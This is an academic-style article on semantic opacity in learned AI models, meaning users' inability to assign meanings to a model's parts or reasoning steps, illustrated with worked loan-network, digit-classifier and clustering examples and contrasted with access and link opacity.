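# Semantic Opacity in Learned AI Models

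## Learned models, levels of description and opacity

A model is semantically opaque to someone whose purpose requires knowing what its parts, or the steps of its reasoning, stand for, but who cannot say. People meet this difficulty when they use models produced by machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer extracts a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The makers of traditional software fully determine its predictions. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), they specify only how the program learns to predict. Since nobody chose the resulting rule, having made the model is not enough to understand it.

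### The components of a learning system

To predict which loan applicants will repay, a bank can use a system like the one in Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). The training sample is the bank's records of past applicants' income, age and home address, and of whether they repaid. A training procedure, an ordinary program that engineers wrote, searches the sample for a formula that connects the personal data with repayment. The formula it finds is the learned model, which the bank applies to new applicants.

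This three-part division comes from Facchini and Termine's 2021 paper *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, which introduced semantic opacity in the present sense. They call the training procedure the "training engine". The last two components are easy to confuse because "algorithm" can mean either one. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. An engineer may know every line of the learning algorithm but very little about the algorithm it produces.

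Many learned models are neural networks. A network consists of neurons, which are small computing units in a series of layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that delivers the prediction. Suppose the bank's network takes three inputs, income, age and years at the current address, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. For one applicant the inputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias. With weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 2.0 and a bias of −0.3, the sum is

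(1.5 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.4) + (2.0 × 0.2) − 0.3 = 0.8.

The neuron then applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so here the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.8. The second hidden neuron, with weights of −1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and a bias of 0.1, gets a sum of −0.1 and outputs 0. The output neuron multiplies the two activations by −2.0 and 1.5, adds the results and 0.6, and gets −1.0. A last function converts this into a probability of about 0.27, which is the model's estimate of this applicant's risk of default.

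The model's parameters are its weights and biases, eleven in this case. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the predictions fit the sample better. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with every applicant. Real networks differ mainly in scale. Buijsman and Durán, in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024), write that networks typically have millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

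The loan calculation can be redone by hand, yet it is not obvious what the 0.8 stands for. According to Beisbart and Räz, scientists who know all the parameters of a large network have the same problem, because the neurons interact in such complex ways that their activity does not map easily onto features that people recognise in the data. Zednik adds that many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual parameters. Knowing those representations is arguably more useful for explaining such a network's behaviour than knowing its weights.

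### Humphreys's definition

Most philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition that predates the current wave of machine learning. Humphreys gave it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), a paper about simulations in science. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.

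This standard is strict, since a single unknown element makes the whole process opaque. Humphreys leaves it to the reader to construct partial and full versions. He also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" in a practical sense that depends on time, money and computing power, so a better analytic technique could reduce the number of essentially opaque systems. This reading is looser than Humphreys's phrase "given the nature of X" suggests.

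The definition leaves open which elements count as relevant. Humphreys says only that this depends on the kind of process. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader may regard a step as a relevant part of the justification, while another finds it trivial enough to omit. So the set R of relevant elements, like K, varies from agent to agent. Zednik counts an element as relevant when the agent can cite it to explain some other element or the system's output. Relevant elements can then be as different as the magnetisation of a hardware register, a string of binary digits, and the goal that the string represents.

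Humphreys describes simulations as too fast and too complex for any human group to reproduce or understand. Creel objects to the weight he puts on speed, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for a person to follow, yet people can still understand it by examining it afterwards. The objection seems right, and the loan network supports it, since its calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second and nothing in it is hidden. If a larger network is hard to understand, the cause must lie in its size, its form or the person looking at it.

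### Does opacity belong to the model or to the user?

Much of the technical literature nevertheless treats opacity as a property of the model alone. Facchini and Termine call this the "received view" among researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI systems understandable. On this view, opacity results from a model's complexity and its "sub-symbolic" format, meaning that it stores numbers where other systems store statements or rules. Neural networks are therefore black boxes, while linear models (weighted sums of the inputs), rule-based systems and decision trees are transparent. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and, if not, whether the applicant has lived at the same address for five years. A person can trace the path from the first question to the prediction.

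Facchini and Termine argue instead that the verdict depends on the users' purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. In their first example, researchers in the computational neuroscience of vision regard deep neural networks as *more* transparent than symbolic models. Both can simulate high-level visual processes, but only the networks also show how a somewhat brain-like architecture could carry them out. In their second example, a molecular biologist wants to understand how mutations in a genome lead to a disease. A decision tree and a neural network are probably equally opaque to this biologist, because neither shows the mechanism by which the mutations cause the disease.

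The vision case rests on a partial likeness between networks and brains. Buijsman and Durán accept that in neuroscience, unlike other sciences, one can argue that networks contain explicit representations of their subject, with artificial neurons standing for real ones and weights for the strength of connections. But they note that artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones, that the usual training method is unrealistic for a brain, and that tiny changes to a picture can lead a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. They advise caution about using networks as models of higher cognition. The vision scientist's preference is therefore reasonable for some questions about the brain and doubtful for others, so it too depends on purpose.

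A defender of the received view could reply that neither case is about the opacity of the model itself. The vision scientist and the biologist want to learn about something outside the model, and a model can be easy to follow yet teach them nothing about it. This reply has some force, and Facchini and Termine themselves treat missing information about a phenomenon as a separate kind of opacity. But the user-relative view does not depend on those two cases. Whether a model is opaque varies with the user even when the question concerns only its inner workings. Beisbart and Räz call decision trees understandable "at least for small trees", and most readers could not follow a tree with thousands of branches. Zednik observes that for many people the learnable parameters are the wrong kind of element to cite in an explanation, so knowing all of them would leave the system as opaque as before.

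Facchini and Termine suggest that the received view is common because most researchers in explainable AI are computer scientists or work in information technology. These researchers want to understand how a system functions and check its reliability, and both tasks are easier on a simple symbolic model. Their ranking is correct for their purposes. On the user-relative view, opacity depends on both the model and the user. Complexity still matters, because people have limited cognitive resources and a bigger model strains them more.

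### Levels of abstraction

If users need different elements, it helps to specify exactly which elements a description includes. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) provides a way to do this, using three definitions. A *typed variable* is a name together with the set of values it may take. An *observable* is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

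An observable is a typed variable together with an interpretation of what it represents. Floridi and Sanders imagine a researcher in Oxford and another in Rome who each define a variable *h* that takes rational numbers as values. In Oxford, *h* represents a person's height in feet, and in Rome it represents the height in metres. The typed variables are identical, but the observables differ because their interpretations differ. The choice of type also depends on the purpose. A driver in Rome can treat the colour of a traffic light as red, amber or green, but someone building the light needs a numerical wavelength.

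No level of description is correct in itself. A wine taster uses observables such as bouquet and acidity, while a buyer uses region, vintage and price. But a level can leave out so much that a system looks like a different kind of thing. Floridi and Sanders describe watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. In this view, a bishop's move looks the same as a rook's sideways move, and whether a move captures a piece seems random. Adding a second view that shows only the rows restores the ordinary game.

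Researchers who build explanation methods also have to choose a level of description. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, notes that an explanation may cover a whole text, a summary of it, or a list of the concepts in it, and that the right choice depends on the needs and expertise of the person who will use the explanation. According to *How can we trust opaque systems* (2025), a researcher debugging a model wants detail that is faithful to the model, while a user deciding whether to trust one prediction will generally prefer a more abstract explanation.

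### One loan model at five levels

Facchini and Termine describe computational systems at five levels, which they adopt from the philosophers Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero. The bank's small network can be described at each level.

The functional specification level covers only what the system computes. For a loan application, the inputs are income, age and years at the address, and the output is a risk of default. Both the bank teller who enters the data and the back-office employee who decides on the loan need this level. Zednik notes that tellers must know the type of each input variable and which output to pass on. Facchini and Termine expect a description of this kind to satisfy a molecular biologist who wants to predict cancer. Their other biologist, to whom every model was opaque, has a different purpose.

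A description at the design specification level gives a procedure for computing that function, usually as a series of states and the transitions between them. The application data become three rescaled inputs, which are used to compute two hidden activations, then a score, and finally a probability. An auditor could learn from this description whether age enters the calculation.

To learn how much age counts, the auditor has to go down to the algorithm design level, which contains the eleven parameters and the exact rule for each transition: multiply by these weights, add this bias, and replace a negative result with zero. A data scientist who checks whether the model is reliable works at this level.

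The algorithm implementation level is the rule written as a program in some programming language, perhaps a page of code and a file with eleven numbers. It matters to the software engineer who maintains the system, since a program that reads age where it should read income will give wrong scores even if the rule is sound. The algorithm execution level, the last one, is the physical run of the program on a particular machine. It matters to the staff who keep the bank's computers working, and occasionally to others, because processors round numbers and rounding could change the decision for an applicant exactly at the cut-off. Matching each level to one user is a simplification, since a computer scientist who checks a learned model may want the last three levels together.

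The scheme of levels of description was made for conventional software and fits learned models imperfectly. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) traces a factorial program from top to bottom. The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. The designers derive a rule from it (return 1 for 0, otherwise multiply the number by the factorial of the number below it), then implement the rule in C and run the code on a machine with enough memory. Each level must satisfy the one above. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) argues that a learned model has no functional specification level of its own, because its function emerges from running the training procedure on the sample. It cites a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to go by the background, because its training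 pictures often showed wolves against snow.

For the loan model, "estimates the risk of default" describes what the bank wanted, but training may have found a different function. The model still has a top level of description, because its inputs and output keep their meanings whatever function connects them. But nobody can derive the model's rule from the specification, as one can for the factorial.

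Accounts also differ in how many levels they use, and the number need not be five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Primiero later used six, with the intention behind the system at the top. Creel uses three: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and the run on particular hardware and data. Creel deliberately considers only skilled and knowledgeable creators and users. Facchini and Termine find that too narrow, since people outside computing may care more about the quality and format of what a system has learned from its data.

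On this account, a learned model is opaque to users who have limited access to the levels of description that suit their knowledge and purposes, and this limited access can also cause semantic opacity. Even full access does not guarantee an interpretation. In the loan network, the first hidden activation has a type, the non-negative numbers, and is interpreted at the algorithm design level as the output of hidden neuron 1. That is enough for the engineer, but an auditor who wants to know which fact about the applicant the 0.8 represents can have all eleven parameters and still not find out.

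## What semantic opacity is

Facchini and Termine explain cases like the auditor and the 0.8 with a distinction from information theory between the structural and semantic aspects of information. The structural aspect of a learned model consists of its mathematical and physical properties, such as its weights and the function each neuron applies. The semantic aspect is the model's interpretation, that is, what the numbers it stores and the operations it performs on them stand for.

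The interpretation does not directly affect how the model runs. The loan network would return a risk of 0.27 for the same applicant whether its first hidden neuron stood for a settled way of life, a property that no language has a word for, or nothing at all. But people need an interpretation to understand what the model has learned. On this account, semantic opacity occurs because the format in which a model stores and processes information prevents users from giving that information a meaning.

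*Towards a Taxonomy of Pragmatic Opacity* (2021), a July draft by Facchini and Termine, uses the term "informational opacity". A December version, *A First Contextual Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (2021), uses "semantic opacity" instead.

### The three circumstances

A toy model helps show when semantic opacity occurs. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) describes a model that takes a coloured picture of a digit and predicts whether the digit is odd or even. An engineer could build it as an ordinary network with, say, fifty hidden neurons between the picture and the answer, or as a concept-based model in which a first stage computes two variables, "number" and "colour", and a last stage predicts odd or even from those two alone.

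Facchini and Termine list three circumstances in which semantic opacity can occur. In one, the learned model has no clear, well-defined interpretation. For example, hidden neuron 12 of the ordinary network may respond to certain curves, some shades of green and the upper stroke of a few sevens, and may not stand for anything definite.

In another, an interpretation exists but the user lacks the cognitive resources, background knowledge or skill to understand it. If the engineer of the concept-based model defines "colour" as three coordinates in a standard colour space, a colour scientist can tell which shade the model has recorded, but a schoolteacher probably cannot.

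In the remaining case, the interpretation gives the stored information a meaning that does not suit the context. For example, "colour" might stand for the average colour of the whole picture, including the background. A user who needs the colour of the digit itself understands this meaning but cannot use it.

In this last case, unlike the others, the user can give the variable a meaning, so the case fits the general definition only if "a meaning" there is short for "a meaning that serves the user's purpose". If the model has kept no information about the digit's own colour, the variable is better described as transparent but unhelpful, because the model is wrong for this user and there is nothing in it left to interpret. If the model has kept that information somewhere and the interpretation on offer does not bring it out, calling the model opaque seems fair. Facchini and Termine do not make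 this distinction, and they give no example of an unsuitable meaning.

### Content opacity and inferential opacity

The account also divides semantic opacity by what the user fails to interpret. *Content opacity* concerns the information a model stores. A rule-based system might store the statement "if the digit is 7, it is odd", and logicians have a standard way of matching its symbols with the things they refer to. A neural network instead stores parameters, which Facchini and Termine say have "a mere instrumental meaning" as the values that keep the prediction error low.

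*Inferential opacity* concerns the steps a model takes to get from its information to an answer. A rule-based system applies rules to statements, while a network calculates with numbers. The network's calculation may have no interpretation, or one that the user lacks the knowledge or capacity to follow. In both cases, the user cannot restate the model's reasoning in understandable terms.

The two forms can occur separately. If the last stage of the concept-based model with well-explained "number" and "colour" variables were a large network, the user could read that the model had identified a green 7, but would have no idea how it got from there to "odd". Conversely, a model might multiply two hidden activations by 2 and −1, add the results, and answer "odd" if the total is positive. Most people can follow this weighted sum, but nobody knows what the two activations represent.

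For inferences, Facchini and Termine mention missing and incomprehensible interpretations but not unsuitable ones, though there seems to be no reason to leave these out. For example, a model might classify a picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training sample. Every step would have a plain meaning, but those meanings would be of little use to a teacher who wants to know whether the model has grasped what makes a number odd.

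### The account as one condition

Facchini and Termine do not state their view as a single condition. The following is a reconstruction from their text:

> A model M is semantically opaque to a user U, for a purpose P and at a level of abstraction L, if and only if M, as described at L, has at least one part or step that matters for P and to which U cannot assign a meaning that U understands and that serves P.

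A user can fail to meet this standard because there is no meaning to assign, because the user does not understand the meaning, or because the meaning does not serve the purpose. Content opacity is the failure to interpret a part, and inferential opacity is the failure to interpret a step.

The purpose and the level come from the end of their paper, where they tie semantic opacity to the user's ability to interpret the levels relevant to the user's purposes. A change of purpose can therefore change whether a network is semantically opaque. If a teacher only wants the digits sorted into odd and even, the hidden neurons are irrelevant to that purpose, so the ordinary network is not semantically opaque to the teacher.

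The condition refers to a level because a user may be able to interpret a model at one level but not another, and more than one level may serve the same purpose. Someone who only needs to know whether colour affects the answer can recolour a few hundred pictures and compare the predictions. This test only requires the functional specification level, at which the model takes a picture and outputs "odd" or "even". The model is opaque to this person at the level of neurons, but this does not affect the test. Opacity becomes an obstacle when the user cannot interpret the model at any level that would serve the purpose.

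### How strong is "cannot"?

"Cannot" might mean that the user is unable to interpret the part now, or that the user never could. The causes that Facchini and Termine name favour the first, weaker reading, since people can acquire background knowledge and skills. If "cannot" meant "never could", a lack of training in colour science would not make anything opaque, and the account would exclude most cases in which a meaning exists but the user cannot understand it. The condition should therefore specify a time, as Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity does. It should also allow for effort, since a teacher who could look up the colour coordinates in a minute is better off than one who would have to study for a year. A sensible reading is "cannot, with the knowledge, tools and time available for the purpose".

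Some failures to understand a model might persist however much it is studied. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, distinguishes a network's size from its form. Even small networks have too many parameters for a person to step through in reasonable time, but Kieval regards this as a practical obstacle rather than one of principle. A linear model can also grow too big to follow, but it stays interpretable because each parameter has its own meaning: how much the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

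A network consists of many layers of nested functions, and nothing links an individual weight to a feature of the phenomenon. Kieval allows that some weights may be meaningless. If they are, even a user with unlimited time could not interpret them, so the choice between readings of "cannot" does not matter for those weights.

### How much must the user be able to interpret?

The reconstruction follows Humphreys's strict standard and counts a model as opaque if even one relevant part resists interpretation. Facchini and Termine's wording does not settle whether one such part is enough, and the strict standard suits some purposes much better than others.

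An inspector who has to certify that the network does not use colour must account for every neuron that contributes to the answer. Interpreting forty-nine neurons out of fifty is not enough, because the fiftieth may carry information about colour. But a researcher looking for ideas about how networks recognise digits can learn something from interpreting only five. If a single uninterpreted neuron made the network opaque to this researcher too, almost every network would be opaque to almost everyone who looks inside, and the term would not be very useful.

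It seems better to say that a model is semantically opaque to a user who cannot interpret enough of the relevant parts and steps for their purpose. Semantic opacity then also comes in degrees. The inspector who can interpret forty-nine neurons is closer to the goal than the inspector who can interpret ten, even though neither can sign the certificate.

The interpretation must also be correct. Suppose a user thinks neuron 12 detects sevens, when it mostly responds to green. The user has assigned the neuron a meaning and understands that meaning. The phrase "serves P" has to exclude such cases, because otherwise a model would count as transparent to a user who confidently misinterpreted it.

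### Later definitions

Later authors who cite the 2021 account or work with Termine have simplified it. De Felice and colleagues, a group that includes Termine, define a model as semantically opaque to a user if and only if its decision-making process rests on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. This definition still refers to the model and the user, but it omits the purpose and the level. It also covers only features, not the structure that connects them. They treat that structure separately under "causal opacity", a user's inability to understand the inner causal structure of the model's decision-making.

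This definition mentions the user, but De Felice and colleagues apply it with little regard to the user. Their main results mark each type of model as semantically transparent or not, and all five types of concept-based model are marked as transparent. For one dataset, of chest X-rays, the language model GPT-4o proposed the concepts. The researchers then removed concept names that were too long, too similar to others or too rarely matched by the images. None of these filters tests whether a given user understands the remaining names.

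*Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (D'Elia, 2025), a doctoral research proposal, describes semantic opacity as the difficulty of working out what a model's learned representations mean in terms humans can understand. The description refers to humans in general, and at one point to the layman, rather than to a particular user. For example, a network that models an epidemic may learn the pattern of transmission without expressing it in terms of the factors epidemiologists use, such as contact rate and incubation period.

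D'Elia pairs semantic opacity with *mechanistic opacity*, the difficulty of specifying how a model's components interact to produce its behaviour, and argues that removing only one of them achieves little. An equation for the model's behaviour helps little if its variables mean nothing, and even meaningful variables have limited value if nobody knows how the model combines them. The second claim is too strong because, as De Felice and colleagues point out, people can correct a wrong concept in a concept-based model while it is in use. An operator who sees that the model has misclassified a 1 as a 7 can correct the error without knowing how the model's last stage works.

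All three definitions count the ordinary network as semantically opaque to a researcher who asks what neuron 12 stands for. They give different results in other cases:

| Model and user | Facchini and Termine | De Felice and colleagues | D'Elia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network; a teacher wants only the answer "odd" or "even" | Not opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| "Colour" as colour-space coordinates; a colour scientist wants to know the shade | Not opaque | Not opaque | Unclear, since a layman could not read them |
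| "Colour" as the average over the picture, which also holds the digit's colour elsewhere; the user needs the digit's colour | Opaque | Not opaque, if the features in use are meaningful | Not opaque, if the representations are meaningful |
| Clear "number" and "colour", tangled last stage; the user wants to know how they lead to the answer | Opaque (inferential) | Not semantically opaque; causally opaque | Not semantically opaque; mechanistically opaque |

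One practical reason to leave out the purpose is that engineers who design a type of model do not know who will use it or what for, but they can at least make sure that its variables have names that people in the field understand. But a model can then count as opaque to people who have no use for an interpretation, and as transparent to people who cannot use it to answer their question.

Treating the steps of reasoning as a separate kind of opacity also has a drawback. A user may know exactly how a model's components interact, down to each multiplication, and still be unable to put the calculation into meaningful terms. This is inferential rather than mechanistic opacity, because the user knows the mechanism. Some of the same researchers have since included the steps in semantic opacity again. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and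 colleagues, 2026) calls a model semantically opaque when its steps cannot be put in terms of the variables and inferential structures that domain experts use.

### Kieval's different use of the term

Before the 2026 paper on networks and representation, Kieval used "semantic opacity" for a different problem. His conference abstract *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) deals with unsupervised models, which look for patterns in data without correct answers to learn from. Scientists have to translate the output of such a model into scientific concepts. Semantic opacity in this sense occurs when the translation depends on theoretical assumptions about the domain that the model is meant to help scientists understand. Kieval considers it especially likely in exploratory research, where theory gives experiments little guidance.

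A small clustering example shows the difficulty. Doctors score six patients with a poorly understood pain disorder from 0 to 10, first for inflammation and then for disturbed sleep: A (1, 2), B (2, 1), C (3, 3), D (7, 8), E (8, 7) and F (9, 9). A common method, k-means, starts with two centres, here patients A and F, and assigns each patient to the nearer one. Patient C is 2.2 away from A and 8.5 away from F, so C joins A's group. Patient D is 8.5 away from A and 2.2 away from F, so D joins F's group. B joins A's group, and E joins F's. The method then moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives (2, 2) and (8, 8), and assigns the patients again. No patient changes group, so the method stops.

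Anyone can check this arithmetic, and the centre (8, 8) plainly means high average scores for inflammation and disturbed sleep. The doctors want to know what kind of group D, E and F form. D, E and F might have a separate disease, or a late stage of the disease that A, B and C have, or they might all come from a clinic that gives high scores. To call the group a late stage, the doctors must assume that the disorder worsens in this way over time. But they hoped to use the clusters to learn how the disorder develops.

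The example also fits Facchini and Termine's account, because the stored information has a clear meaning that does not suit the purpose. Other cases count as opaque under only one of the two accounts. The ordinary odd-or-even network has a hidden neuron that nobody can interpret, but its output needs no translation, so it is not opaque in Kieval's sense. Cases can also differ in whether anyone has the missing knowledge. A colour scientist can help a teacher who cannot read colour coordinates, but the doctors who cannot classify their second group may have no expert to ask, because the knowledge they need does not exist yet.

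Kieval argues that explainable-AI methods are not well suited to this problem, and for the six patients that is mostly right. The explanation for why patient E was put in the second group would be two high scores, which the doctors already know. Such methods could still rule out some interpretations of the groups. If they showed that a larger model grouped patients mainly by clinic, the doctors could stop looking for a disease.

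The doctors can also partly escape this circularity by adopting "late stage" as a working guess and following patients A, B and C for five years. If the patients' scores rise towards (8, 8), the guess gains support from data not used in the clustering. This kind of semantic opacity can therefore be temporary, although the clustering model alone will not remove it.

Kieval's CV from January 2026 lists talks on semantic opacity between December 2021 and November 2022 but no publication under that title. The first talk was two days before the date on the draft in which Facchini and Termine introduced their own use of the term, so the two uses probably arose independently. Some of his talks in 2023 and 2024 were about how neuroscientists form concepts while exploring data.

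In the 2026 paper, Kieval does not use the term but returns to the role of background theory. Kieval argues that methods for finding interpretable features in a trained network mainly explain the network, and do not necessarily give scientists a usable representation of the phenomenon. Theory can also help by guiding the network's design. The designers of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, built in the requirement that its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Constraints like this give scientists some reason to trust that the network has picked up real structure, even when they cannot tell what its parts stand for. The doctors with their six patients have little theory of this kind to build into a network.

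## How it differs from other kinds of opacity

Facchini and Termine distinguish semantic opacity from access opacity and link opacity. A model has *access opacity* for users who cannot locate the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling it, or who cannot tell what role each element plays. This may be because its designers keep details secret, the users lack background knowledge, the model is too large, or its format is too unfamiliar. A model has *link opacity* when it gives scientists too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon it models.

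### A readable rule and a closed model

A rule can be semantically opaque to people who have to explain its results, even when they have complete access to it. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic finds a card with this rule: work out 3a + 2b − c, and refer the patient to a specialist if the total is above 10. The latest patient's file gives a = 2, b = 4 and c = 1, so the total is 13 and the clinic refers the patient. The receptionist can compute every result, can see that c counts against a referral, and can predict that the total would have been 9 if b had been 2. But if the patient asks for the reason, the receptionist can only answer that b was high, without knowing whether b is a pain score, a blood value or the number of earlier visits.

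Facchini and Termine connect the access opacity of a learned model with its mathematical and physical properties, so an element's "role" here is what it does in the calculation. A person can therefore fully know b's role without knowing what b measures. If "role" also covered what an element refers to, every case of semantic opacity would also be a case of access opacity, and the two kinds could not be independent.

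The opposite case is a closed model with a good manual. Suppose a factory rents a model that monitors its pumps, and the maker keeps the code and weights secret. For each pump, the operator sees scores from 0 to 1 for "overheating", "leak" and "worn bearing". The manual explains what each score measures and that the model recommends stopping a pump when any score passes 0.8. If a pump gets 0.9 for overheating, the operator knows why the model recommends stopping it and can check the cooling. Access opacity is severe, because the operator can't see how the model turned sensor readings into 0.9. But the operator understands the scores, which are the parts that matter for choosing a repair. This assumes that the manual is right, which the operator can test for the overheating score with a thermometer.

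### Clear variables, missing causes

Link opacity can also occur without semantic opacity. Facchini and Termine note that a learning system could easily infer Charles's law from measurements. The law states that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its absolute temperature, so a gas that fills 3 litres at 300 kelvin fills 4 litres at 400. Any physics student understands "volume", "temperature" and the proportion between them. But the law does not include molecules, so it does not explain the mechanism that makes gases expand.

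Causal questions raise the same difficulty. Observations can show what to expect if one *sees* salt in the water, but they do not by themselves show what would happen if one *added* salt, or what would have happened if one had added it earlier. In 2021 Facchini and Termine thought that the available learning systems were usually limited to the first type of question, because they could not form hypotheses that went beyond their data. This judgement was about the systems of the time and does not follow from the definition of link opacity, so scientists have to check what each model conveys.

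Faron Ray makes a related distinction in *Machine Learning* (2022), a set of abstracts from the PSA 2022 philosophy of science conference. Ray separates the features that cause a model's prediction from the causes in the world that make those features useful for predicting. In the factory, a high temperature reading causes the alarm, while a blocked cooling pipe may be why high temperatures precede breakdowns. The operator can fully understand why the alarm went off without knowing about the pipe.

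### Burrell's mismatch and Boge's two dimensions

An older classification, published by Jenna Burrell in 2016, distinguished opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the way algorithms operate at scale. Facchini and Termine match these forms with their three causes of access opacity, but the third form corresponds only partially. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the ways people reason and assign meanings. The number of dimensions is a matter of size and therefore of access, but the mismatch with how people assign meanings is semantic opacity.

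One of Burrell's examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its internal weights do not correspond to the bars, curves and diagonals that a person would mention. Another example is a spam filter, which uses statistical weights for words, whereas a person recognises a "Nigerian prince" email as a fraud by its story. Anyone could inspect a filter that used only five words, and each word would have a clear meaning, but no step in the filter would correspond to the thought that a stranger is promising money in order to steal some.

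In 2022, Florian Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data during training, while *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned, meaning which features of the data make it succeed. Boge counts them as independent dimensions because researchers can study either one using variables that leave out the other.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, measured how much information each hidden layer held about the input and about the right answer during training. The layers first gained information about the answer and later lost information about the input. The data were patterns of dots on a sphere that could have represented anything. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek instead asked which physical quantities a network used to detect a hypothetical new particle. They removed information about one quantity at a time from simulated data. For one version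 of the particle, the network failed as soon as they removed information about the particle's mass. For another version, the network could still partly detect the particle until they also removed information about a second quantity, related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

What-opacity is more similar to semantic opacity, but the particle study shows a difference. The physicists experimented on the inputs and found that the network relied on mass, which reduced its what-opacity. They did not find any neuron that stood for mass, and the hidden neurons remained uninterpreted.

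How-opacity is less closely related to semantic opacity. An engineer could not work out what any of a network's activations represents from a complete record of how training changed its parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) calls the lack of understanding of such changes "learning opacity" and contrasts it with "prediction opacity", which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes. Even designers with full access to the training process do not fully understand some of its phenomena, such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to handle new cases long after it has fitted its training sample. Stein and Raidl attribute this to the complexity of the process, in which small differences in the starting weights can grow, updates feed back into later updates, and the course of training is sensitive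 to the data. Assigning meanings to the parts of the finished network would not explain any of these effects.

### Is size the only source?

In 2023, Anders Søgaard argued that parts without defined meanings do not make a model opaque, which challenges the whole notion of semantic opacity. Søgaard calls a model *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input.

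The argument relies on testing whether a property is a source of opacity by adding it to a small model that everyone considers transparent, such as a decision tree, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a large network would be a worse test, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons.

Søgaard then considers parts without a ready-made meaning, comparing hidden neurons to the compound variables that scientists use all the time, such as mass, which is volume multiplied by density. Suppose a delivery firm's decision tree sends parcels with a mass above 5 kg by freight. A parcel with a volume of 0.002 cubic metres and a density of 3,000 kg per cubic metre has a mass of 6 kg, so it goes by freight. Combining two variables into one does not make the tree harder to understand. Søgaard also cites clustering methods such as k-means, which sorted the six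 pain patients earlier. Their clusters need not match any category in the world, yet specialists traditionally count these methods as transparent.

Size causes a different kind of opacity. A naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each piece of evidence separately and combines the weights, can judge whether a film review is positive or negative from its words. For a 50-word review, a person can explain that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. If a review contains thousands of relevant words, nobody can keep all their weights in mind at once, even though each one is easy to look up.

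Continuous numbers and nonlinear functions don't make a model inference-opaque either, since small trees that contain them are easy to understand. So among the properties Søgaard tests, only size makes a model inference-opaque. Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only source, but proposes as a bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque.

However, the examples keep their labels. If "mass", "volume" and "density" become z, p and q, the tree multiplies p by q to get z and answers "yes" if z is above 5. This version is as easy to follow as the original, but a clerk who has only this version cannot say what z stands for. Similarly, in the k-means example, doctors can interpret the cluster centre (8, 8) as strong inflammation and badly disturbed sleep only because they know what the two scores measure. The examples therefore show that people can follow a small model,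 but do not show whether people can interpret its parts. The receptionist's card is semantically opaque even though it passes Søgaard's test for transparency.

Søgaard could answer that the inputs of a real network usually have labels, so a user can write out the meaning of any hidden neuron as a formula. For the loan network's first hidden neuron, the formula combines income, age and years at the address. If this formula counts as the neuron's meaning, the only obstacle in a bigger network is its size, which makes the formulas too long.

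That is a good answer for an auditor who only asks whether age enters the calculation, but it doesn't help one who asks what the 0.8 stands for, because no familiar fact about an applicant corresponds to this mixture. Mass is a special case because physicists already had many uses for the product of volume and density. Søgaard's conclusion seems right about following a model, but it extends to interpreting one only if any formula over labelled inputs counts as a meaning.

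The difference affects the choice of remedy. Søgaard recommends approximating large networks with smaller models, though this loses some faithfulness. The reduction has to be drastic, because pruning 19 out of every 20 parameters still leaves 50,000 in a network of a million. Yet even a model with eleven parameters can leave the auditor's question unanswered. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, suggest that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. A smaller model helps a user who loses track of the calculation, but the receptionist needs labels.

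### Does science need interpretable parts?

Facchini and Termine call the three kinds of opacity independent and state that none is a sufficient condition for another. But they also claim that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever a user cannot clearly interpret the levels of description relevant to understanding the phenomenon. Taken literally, this makes one sort of semantic opacity sufficient for link opacity, which is hard to reconcile with independence. The two claims are compatible if independence holds for semantic opacity in general and the causal claim applies only to users who want to understand the phenomenon.

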